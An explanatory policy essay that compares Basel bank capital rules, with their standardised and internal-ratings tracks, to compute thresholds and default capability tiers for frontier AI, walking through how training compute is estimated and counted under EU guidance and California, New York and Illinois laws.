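# Compute thresholds and default capability tiers as a standardized approach to frontier AI obligations

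## How bank regulation combines standard rules with banks' own models

Compute thresholds and capability tiers are two ways of deciding which AI models come under which legal duties. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, above which a duty applies. A capability tier is a class of models that can do similar things, and each tier has its own set of safeguards. A regulator can assign tiers by default, using a rule to place a model in a tier until evidence justifies moving it. Thresholds and default tiers are easy to apply but crude, because a developer generally knows things about its model that the rules don't take into account. The regulator therefore has to decide whether a developer may ever substitute its own assessment for the rule and, if so, on what terms.

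Bank supervisors have argued over a similar question since the 1990s. A bank knows its borrowers better than its supervisor does, but it also makes more money if it can describe those borrowers as safe. Supervisors settled on two tracks: any bank can use the regulator's standard figures, and a bank that earns permission can use its own estimates instead. A regulator could build the same two tracks for advanced AI, with compute thresholds and default capability tiers as the standard figures. Whether that would work depends a good deal on how the banking version works.

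### What bank capital is for

A bank gets most of the money it lends from depositors and bondholders, as debt that it must repay in full. Shareholders supply the rest, which is roughly the bank's capital. Capital in this sense is a source of funding for loans, not cash in a vault.

Suppose a bank has €1,000 million of loans, funded with €920 million of debt and €80 million of capital. If borrowers fail to repay €50 million, the shareholders lose €50 million and every depositor still gets their money. If borrowers fail to repay €100 million, the capital is gone and the bank is €20 million short of what it owes.

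Supervisors make banks hold more capital than they would otherwise choose to. The European Central Bank explainer *Understanding the EU banking sector's capital framework* (Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy, 2026) says this is so that shareholders, rather than depositors and other creditors, can absorb unexpected losses in all but very unlikely scenarios.

Some borrowers default every year, and a bank can forecast the average loss and cover it through interest and provisions. Capital is for "unexpected" losses, which occur in years when losses run far above that average. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) adds that a bank could in principle lose its whole loan book in one year, but that holding capital against so remote an event would be economically inefficient. Holding less capital frees money for profitable lending but makes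 insolvency more likely, so a bank's shareholders and its supervisor will not always agree on how much to hold.

### From a loan to a capital requirement

The international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions that meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. Its members agree to implement the standards in their own jurisdictions. In the United States, three federal regulators write the capital rules and often model them on the Basel agreements (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

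For an ordinary loan the calculation is one line:

capital requirement = exposure × risk weight × 8%

A bank calculates a loan's risk-weighted assets by multiplying the amount it has at stake (the exposure) by a percentage that is higher for riskier loans (the risk weight). The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* standard sets minimum total capital at 8% of the bank's risk-weighted assets.

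Suppose a bank lends €100 million to a company with no credit rating. The risk weight for such a company is 100%, so the risk-weighted assets are €100 million and the capital requirement is €8 million. Shareholders must fund at least €8 million of the loan, and the bank may borrow the other €92 million.

The capital a bank needs rises or falls in proportion to the risk weight. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* chapter gives unrated companies a weight of 85% if their group's annual sales are €50 million or less, so a bank lending €100 million across many such firms would need €6.8 million of capital. Project finance, such as a loan to build a power plant, has a weight of 130% until the project is operating. A bank lending €100 million for the plant would need €10.4 million of capital before then, and €8 million once the plant is running and paying down its debt.

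The 8% is a floor, and supervisors add buffers to it. Within the 8%, the Basel minimum for the highest-quality capital is 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, but Dzezulskis and colleagues put the actual requirement for that capital at about 11.2% for the euro area's significant banks in 2026. The 8% figure is still the right one for comparing tracks, because the buffers are percentages of the same risk-weighted assets.

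### Two ways to arrive at the risk weight

The only contentious part of that calculation is the risk weight, which the regulator sets under the standardised approach. The bank classifies the borrower and looks up the weight in a table. In countries that allow it, the borrower's credit rating can determine the row. A bank that disagrees with the weight has little room to dispute it. For a rated company, the Basel Committee requires the bank to do its own due diligence and to use a higher weight if the borrower looks riskier than its rating suggests, but due diligence can never lower the weight.

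Under the internal ratings-based approach, or IRB, the bank estimates the main inputs to the risk weight itself. There are three to know:

- Probability of default is the share of borrowers in a given risk grade that the bank expects to default within a year.
- Loss given default is the percentage of the exposure that the bank would lose if the borrower did default, after selling any collateral.
- Exposure at default is the amount the borrower would owe at that moment, including credit it has not yet drawn but probably would.

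Suppose the bank estimates a 0.5% probability of default on its €100 million loan and a 40% loss given default. Multiplying these by the loan amount gives an expected loss of €200,000 a year, which the bank should cover out of interest and provisions. The capital requirement comes from a formula that estimates losses in a very bad year, roughly the worst in a thousand, and subtracts the expected loss. For a loan with two and a half years to run, these inputs produce a risk weight of about 62%, so the bank needs just under €5 million of capital instead of the €8 million required under the standardised approach. The bank gets this relief of about €3 million only because a supervisor accepted its estimates.

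Even when banks use their own models, the Basel Committee sets the formula and limits which inputs they may supply, according to its *IRB approach* overview. In the "foundation" version, the bank estimates only the probability of default and takes the other two values from the supervisor. In the "advanced" version, it estimates all three. The committee bars the advanced version for loans to other banks and to companies in groups with annual revenues above €500 million, and it bars IRB altogether for shareholdings.

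The two tracks arrived in stages, according to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. Basel I introduced the 8% ratio in 1988, with weights that regulators fixed. A 1996 amendment first let banks use their own models for trading risks, and Basel II introduced IRB for loans in 2004. After the 2007–09 financial crisis and what BIS calls "a worrying degree of variability" in banks' calculations, the 2017 reforms constrained the models and set a minimum, the output floor, for the total they can produce.

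### What permission involves

A bank needs its supervisor's explicit approval to use IRB, a condition that the Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) guidelines restate. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* chapter on minimum requirements sets out what the bank must demonstrate at the start and for as long as it uses the approach. Its rating system must rank borrowers by risk and quantify that risk consistently and reasonably accurately. The system must have at least seven grades for companies that have not defaulted, with written definitions clear enough for an outsider to reproduce the ratings. The bank must also use the system in its own business, which makes it harder to keep one set of estimates for lending decisions and a more optimistic set for the supervisor. Where data are limited, the estimates must be conservative.

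A bank that falls short of these requirements must produce a plan to meet them again or show that the lapse is immaterial. If it does neither, the supervisor reconsiders its eligibility and may ask for extra capital in the meantime.

Other conditions are meant to stop a bank from modelling only the loans where its own estimates come out low and leaving the rest on standard weights. A bank that adopts IRB for some of its corporate loans is expected to extend it to all of them, though the supervisor may allow a phased rollout. The Basel Committee also allows a bank to return voluntarily to the standardised approach only in extraordinary circumstances and with the supervisor's approval. A country can implement only the standardised approaches and still comply with Basel.

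From here on, "default track" means the rules for everyone who lacks permission to rely on their own risk assessment. "Own-assessment track" means the rules for those who have that permission, and whose assessments therefore help determine what they must do. In Basel's treatment of credit risk, the standardised approach is the default track and IRB is the own-assessment track.

### The parallel for frontier AI

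A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and each law draws the line in its own way. The developer is the company that trains it. An obligation is something the developer must do because it has trained or released such a model. The main kinds are:

- testing the model for dangerous abilities;
- publishing a safety framework, a document that explains how the company finds and limits severe risks;
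- reporting safety incidents;
- securing the model against theft, above all the file of learned numbers that engineers call its weights (no relation to risk weights);
- submitting to an outside audit.

California, New York and Illinois have already enacted frontier AI statutes on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Outside audits are at an earlier stage. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes California laws from September 2026 that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. In December six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will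 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledge is voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The proposed parallel lines up like this:

| | Banks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Default track | The regulator's risk weight | A compute threshold or presumptive tier |
| Own-assessment track | IRB permission | Permission to rely on the developer's own assessment |
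| Relief from moving across | Capital saved | Obligations relieved |

A developer whose model crossed the compute threshold or was placed in a high capability tier would have to meet the standard obligations for that threshold or tier. To get lighter ones, it would first have to convince a regulator that its method for assessing models was sound, much as a bank does with its rating system.

Current practice in AI is quite far from this. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires a developer to publish a framework explaining how it identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks and how it secures unreleased model weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The duty to publish is the same for every developer the law covers, but each developer largely chooses its own safeguards and needs nobody's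 permission to do so. In banking terms, every developer above the threshold uses something like the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach from the first day, without the approval process or the regulator's formula.

There is a case for continuing without a default track. The American Enterprise Institute argues that the law should begin by making developers disclose what they do, because AI moves too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. A default track has to spell out its requirements, and a list of required tests for AI models might be out of date within a year, whereas a 100% risk weight for unrated companies can stay in place for decades without doing much harm. The counterargument is that without a default, a regulator has no standard requirements to apply when a developer's own assessment turns out to be poor.

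Other writers have borrowed different parts of Basel. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) draws on the post-2008 concern with risks that build up across a whole sector, and proposes an early warning and response system for the AI that labs use internally. The two-track comparison is narrower and covers how one firm's obligations are set and who does the assessing.

### An amount against a yes or no

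The parallel is weakest in the last row of the table. A capital requirement is an amount, so it can be adjusted in proportion to estimated risk. When the bank's estimates lowered the risk weight on its loan from 100% to 62%, the requirement fell by 38%. Most AI obligations, such as incident reporting, either apply or do not, so they cannot be scaled in this way.

Under the standardised approach, a loan of €99 million to an unrated company needs €7.92 million of capital and a loan of €101 million needs €8.08 million, so nobody has much reason to care which side of €100 million a loan falls on. By contrast, an AI model trained with 1% more compute than a threshold may carry a full set of obligations while one trained with 1% less carries none, although the two are probably about equally dangerous. Developers therefore have a strong reason to care which side of the threshold a model falls on,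 and an AI regulator has to worry more than a bank regulator about where the line sits and how accurately anyone can measure a model's compute.

A bank adds up risk-weighted assets over thousands of loans, so a standard weight that is too high for one borrower and too low for another may still give a roughly correct total. Errors in the obligations placed on different AI models do not cancel out in this way, because needless testing of a harmless model does not make up for tests that a dangerous model should have had but missed.

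Some obligations come in degrees. An audit can be yearly or quarterly, a security standard can have levels, and a round of testing can last two days or two months. Capability tiers use these degrees to replace one large step in obligations with several smaller ones.

The AI obligation could also be an amount of money. In *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk*, Peter proposes that AI labs hold actual capital in proportion to the misalignment risk of their models, roughly the risk that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Risk weights would then carry over almost literally, but their inputs would be hard to check. Borrowers default every year, so a bank can compare its estimated probability of default with a long record of companies that did and did not repay. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes from AI models, and without one it is hard to see how a developer or a regulator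 could defend a risk weight of 62% over one of 100%.

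## What training compute measures

The size of a training run is harder to establish than the size of a loan, which a supervisor can look up in the bank's accounts. Developers have to estimate training compute, the estimate depends on which operations they count, and outsiders have few ways to check it.

### Operations, speed, cost and use

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that it uses to predict what comes next in a text. To train it, a developer feeds it text and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. This takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

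FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, one chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the amount above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Developers reach it in weeks or months by running thousands of faster chips at once.

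Compute also differs from cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in rented chips and 10^26 about $70 million, but the price of an operation halves roughly every two years. The final training run can also be a small part of a developer's spending. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the information company Thomson Reuters made by further training an existing open model. The chips for the final run cost less than $450,000, while the whole project cost about $40 million, most of it for research, engineering and experiments.

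Training compute also leaves out inference, the compute used to run a finished model for its users. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing threshold that counts inference.

### Where the 6 comes from

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. This forward pass produces a prediction. In the backward pass, the chip traces the error in that prediction back through the model's layers and calculates how much each parameter contributed to it. Each of these two tasks takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six for each token. The chip updates the parameters only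 once per large batch of tokens, which adds almost nothing to the total.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include this formula, citing a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. The formula leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of text the model reads at once, so it underestimates the compute used to train on very long documents.

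Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, from the end of the same year, has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts": the parameters are in groups, and the model uses only some of the groups, about 37 billion parameters, for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold, but would wrongly count operations that the chips never performed. The Commission offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For other models,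 a developer multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each.

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves. It is often well under half because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a small open model whose main stage of training took about 235,000 A100 hours at 21% utilisation, which comes to 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Utilisation fell to 14% and then 8% in later stages, so using 21% throughout would have overstated the compute for those stages.

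Chen and colleagues estimate that Thomson's added training used about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, though the estimate varies by a factor of 2.2 depending on the utilisation they assume. The figure is plausible given the company's hardware. Thomson never had more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and the final run lasted three weeks. At full speed, those chips could have performed about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, so the estimate implies a utilisation of around 30%.

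The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the model could be on either side of the threshold. Most models are too far from the threshold for this to matter.

### Which operations count

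The larger disagreements are about which compute to count. Developers used to put nearly all their compute into pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. They now also use compute to generate training data with other models and to run reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts.

The Commission published its counting rules in July 2025. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the developer should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For the much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which indicates that a model is general-purpose, the developer should count only compute that directly updated the parameters.

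Here is how the rule for the higher threshold would apply to an invented model:

| Activity | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 | Yes |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | 3.0 | No |
| Safety testing | 0.2 | No |

The developer would report 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. Pre-training compute alone would be well below it, and the total for all compute would be 1.37 × 10^25 FLOP.

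The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but the general rule covers it, including the operations used to generate attempts. The annex excludes the training of separate "reward models" that score those attempts.

Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training on it. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and says the compute for all 100 counts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because it needs only a forward pass, while training on a token takes about six. If the same model does both and the developer keeps one sample in ten, generation takes about 20 operations per parameter for every token kept, over three times as many as training. However, compute spent on publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because it may be impossible to distinguish that data from other public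 text. On a literal reading, a developer slightly over the threshold could get back under it by publishing its synthetic data.

Training compute excludes failed experiments because they contribute only what people learned from them. It also excludes the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs are then used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

If a developer merges several models by combining or averaging their parameters, the training compute for all of them counts. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would give a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold even though neither model does alone. Many merges combine variants of a single pre-trained model, and the guidelines don't explain whether the shared pre-training counts once or twice. Counting it once seems the natural reading, since that training ran only once.

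Later fine-tuning by the original developer, meaning further training on a smaller and more specific set of data, counts toward the model's total. A model can therefore cross the threshold after its release, and the Commission expects developers to keep counting compute.

### The one-third rule

The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The limit is relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is classed as posing systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it isn't.

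The result can depend on what the modifier knows. Thomson Reuters's base model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, uses 17 billion parameters per token. Alibaba probably trained it on more than about 13.5 trillion tokens, since the Commission's examples include much smaller models trained on 36 trillion. In that case, the 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP that Thomson Reuters added is less than a third of the original training compute. But if Thomson Reuters had no way to estimate the original figure, and the base model wasn't in the systemic-risk class, the added compute would be about 14 times the fallback limit.

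The rules also leave a gap when one company modifies another's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The resulting model took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the second company doesn't become a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The first company doesn't have to count what others do to its model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third and that it may change its approach as they grow.

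These rules seem to have stayed the same since. The European Commission's web page still offered the July 2025 text in May 2026, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still listed 10^23 FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose models at the end of July. Experts and EU governments had pressed for an update to the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but as of April the Commission had not committed to one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

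Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that recounting after every round of fine-tuning would be very burdensome. The 1% figure dates from 2024, before developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, so it is a weak basis for excluding the later stages now. The burden argument still holds for the many companies that make small changes to other people's models, which is roughly the group the one-third rule exempts.

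### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to come with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk, but each of these relationships is loose. The researcher Sara Hooker had already questioned in 2024 whether compute tracks risk well enough to regulate by, and warned that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler answer that a crude measure can still be good enough to decide which models deserve a closer look, if it has some practical advantages over the alternatives.

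Compute has the advantage of being a single number that is easy to calculate, but the total for the invented model above nearly doubles depending on what its developer includes. Heim and Koessler argue that the exact method isn't critical because the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. This is convincing for a regulator who wants to catch the newest generation of models and doesn't mind missing a few stragglers, but less so for a developer close to the threshold, who needs to know whether the law applies.

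Compute is also hard to game. A developer could deliberately make a capable model do badly on a test, but training the same kind of model with less compute makes it worse. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler regard that as ordinary progress, not evasion.

A developer can know how much compute a model will use before training starts, because large runs tie up thousands of chips and companies plan them carefully. Knowing this early is useful because nobody can test the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, and some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, are needed during training. The Commission also relies on developers knowing early. It expects them to estimate their compute before the main run and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Compute is easier to predict for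 pre-training than for later rounds of reinforcement learning, which developers may decide on only after seeing how the model turns out.

Large training runs are expensive, so a compute threshold spares small firms and academics. If the threshold stays fixed, this protection weakens as prices fall. At the rate of price decline that Heim and Koessler cite, a run that cost $7 million when they wrote would cost about $3 million at the end of 2026. A developer that uses little training compute also isn't necessarily small, as Thomson's $40 million budget illustrates.

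Heim and Koessler conclude that crossing a threshold should trigger light obligations, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They would allow a few precautionary safeguards to depend on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary, which is close to a default track that developers can leave.

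### Checking a developer's figure

The remaining premise is that outsiders can check a developer's compute figure. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and could confirm the figure without seeing the customer's data or the design of its model. Two years later, however, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on developers' own figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed all its training runs.

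A default track based on compute would therefore involve some self-assessment. The developer chooses the estimation method and the utilisation figure, and it holds all the records. But it has less discretion than a bank using its own risk models, because the counting rules are public and the arithmetic is simple.

Public disclosure would help a little. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about their models, checks whether they publish the final training run's compute to one significant figure, the number and type of chips, and the length of the run. With all of this information, anyone could repeat the rough check on Thomson above, which would expose an error of a factor of ten but probably not one of 30%.

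The EU can also demand information. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent model providers its first formal requests three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The threat of a fine gives developers a reason to answer honestly, but the regulator still needs something to compare their answers with.

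Cloud billing records are the best candidate today. Ansari rates them as usable now but notes that each cloud company sees only its own customers. A developer that splits a run between two providers, or owns its data centres, would escape a check based on any one company's records. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use. It is 95% accurate in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to disguise the work.

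Another approach is to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but located the facilities holding only 15% of them. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month, so a data centre near the limit of what satellites can detect is big enough to cross it. Locating a data centre also doesn't show what its chips have been computing.

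The most direct way to confirm a compute figure would be a meter on the chip. The H100 already has counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers had begun in 2026, the meters could be widespread between 2031 and 2034. Until then, auditors will have to rely mainly on the developer's training logs and cloud bills.

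## Compute thresholds in law and in proposals

Legislators have adopted compute thresholds even though outsiders can't easily check how much compute a developer has used. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26. The legal consequences of crossing these thresholds differ just as much.

### Filter, presumption and conclusive rule

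A law can use a compute threshold as an initial filter. Developers who cross it have to report the training run or test the model, and any heavier duties depend on the findings.

A law can also presume that every model above the threshold is high-risk. The developer must then meet the duties for high-risk models unless it provides good enough evidence that its model is an exception.

Under a conclusive rule, a developer above the compute threshold must fulfill the duties even if it can show that its model is harmless. It can still argue that it used less compute than the regulator thinks.

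Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that performs worse than free models from two years earlier. Under a filter, the developer reports the run, tests the model and probably has no further duties. Under a presumption, it has the full duties until it persuades the regulator that the model is weak. Under a conclusive rule, it has the full duties even if it can show that the model is weak.

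Of these, only the presumption has both parts of the banking arrangement, a default and a way to leave it. A conclusive rule sets a default but provides no alternative to it.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the clearest example of a filter. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report their plans, security and test results to the federal government, but it didn't prescribe safeguards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

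### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act defines a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models on the market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a rule that *Beyond Training* lists as in force. A developer of any size must then evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

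Crossing 10^25 FLOP puts a model in the systemic-risk class provisionally, since its developer can argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the class if its capabilities or reach are comparable. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

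South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP. Companies must identify and reduce risks throughout a covered system's life and prepare for safety incidents. Meeting the threshold doesn't seem to be enough for a system to be covered, because the government also considers how advanced the system is and how widely it could affect people's safety and rights. If so, the threshold mainly narrows down which systems the government assesses on those other criteria.

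### The American state laws

California's SB 53, the transparency act that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the model for the New York and Illinois laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with a law that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits.

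The three laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds. Any developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| | Compute line | What crossing it triggers | Second condition | Who can change the line | Can evidence of low risk lift the duties? |
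|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10^25 | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | None | Commission, by delegated act | Yes, exceptionally |
| California SB 53, in force | 10^26 | Release report, incident reports within 15 days | Revenue above $500 million adds a safety framework | Legislature | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Release report, incident reports within 72 hours | Same, plus registration | Legislature | No |
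| Illinois act, in stages from January 2027 | 10^26 | Release report, incident reports within 72 hours | Same, plus registration and yearly audits | Legislature | No |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | 10^26 | Release report, incident reports within 72 hours | Revenue and AI spending add duties in two steps | Commerce Department, upwards only | No |

The duties that depend on compute alone are light. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a smaller developer's release report includes the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework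 and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

These laws conclusively determine who has duties, but the main duty is to assess one's own models. A large developer whose model turned out to be weak would still have to write a framework, but it could apply the framework, find little risk and adopt few safeguards. In practice the threshold works much like a filter, except that the developer does the scrutinising. The lack of a rebuttal procedure is therefore less harsh than it sounds, though it would be a bigger problem if the same rule required fixed safeguards.

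Revenue also affects enforcement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for large frontier developers. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the first chamber also restricts its fines to large frontier developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue that failed to report a dangerous incident would violate both acts without facing those fines.

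New York also exempts universities in the state that are doing academic research. In Illinois, large developers must register from January 2027 and must publish frameworks and hire auditors from January 2028.

All three laws apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The laws' future is uncertain. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a light national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act.

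### What the state laws count

The American laws count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. They don't mention synthetic data, whereas the European Commission counts the compute used to generate it when the data are private.

This could matter for a model near the threshold. If the invented model from the discussion of the Commission's counting rules used ten times as much compute, pre-training would take 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP, reinforcement learning 2.0 × 10^25 and private synthetic data 1.5 × 10^25. The Commission's method would give a total of 1.05 × 10^26. Counting only the activities on the American list would give 9.0 × 10^25, which is below the state threshold. Under the laws, the total "shall include" the listed activities, so a court could decide that the list is incomplete and that synthetic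 data count too.

The rules also differ for companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission treats them as providers if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. A company that uses 10^25 FLOP to improve another company's 2 × 10^26 FLOP model would therefore seem to have no duties in either state. The Illinois text doesn't specify whose compute counts, so whether such a company has duties there is more open to dispute.

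New York's original Senate bill counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself, however little compute the distillation took. Negotiators dropped this rule from the final law, so a developer can distil a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP into one that takes 10^24 FLOP to train, and the smaller model is outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

### From the cost of a model to the size of a company

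Earlier bills based the second condition on the model's training cost. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. New York's original bill used the same two thresholds.

As compute gets cheaper, a cost condition raises the effective compute threshold. By Heim and Koessler's price estimates, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and should buy over 3 × 10^26 by the end of 2026, so the threshold would more than double in two years without anyone deciding to change it.

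Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the same compute threshold but replaces the condition on the model's cost with one on the company's revenue, and requires far less. New York's lawmakers then dropped their cost condition to match California (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, 2026).

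The revenue threshold also changed during the debate on SB 53. To meet objections, the bill's supporters raised it from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

### Who can move the line

The same list of changes shows that California gave up its quickest way to correct a bad threshold. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Under the final law, the legislature has to pass any change, and the Department of Technology sends it recommendations every year, the first by 1 January 2027.

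An annual recommendation is weaker than what the state's own advisers called for, because it cannot change the threshold unless the legislature acts on it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised policymakers to ensure that they could update the numbers over time and replace the metric itself if it stopped working.

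SB 53 gives the department criteria for a good definition. A developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Compute does well on advance notice and fairly well on simplicity. It does poorly on verification, so the department could have reason to suggest a different measure.

New York and Illinois also rely on recommendations to their legislatures, starting in 2028 and 2029. New York's regulator can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements, but the act doesn't expressly let it change the threshold.

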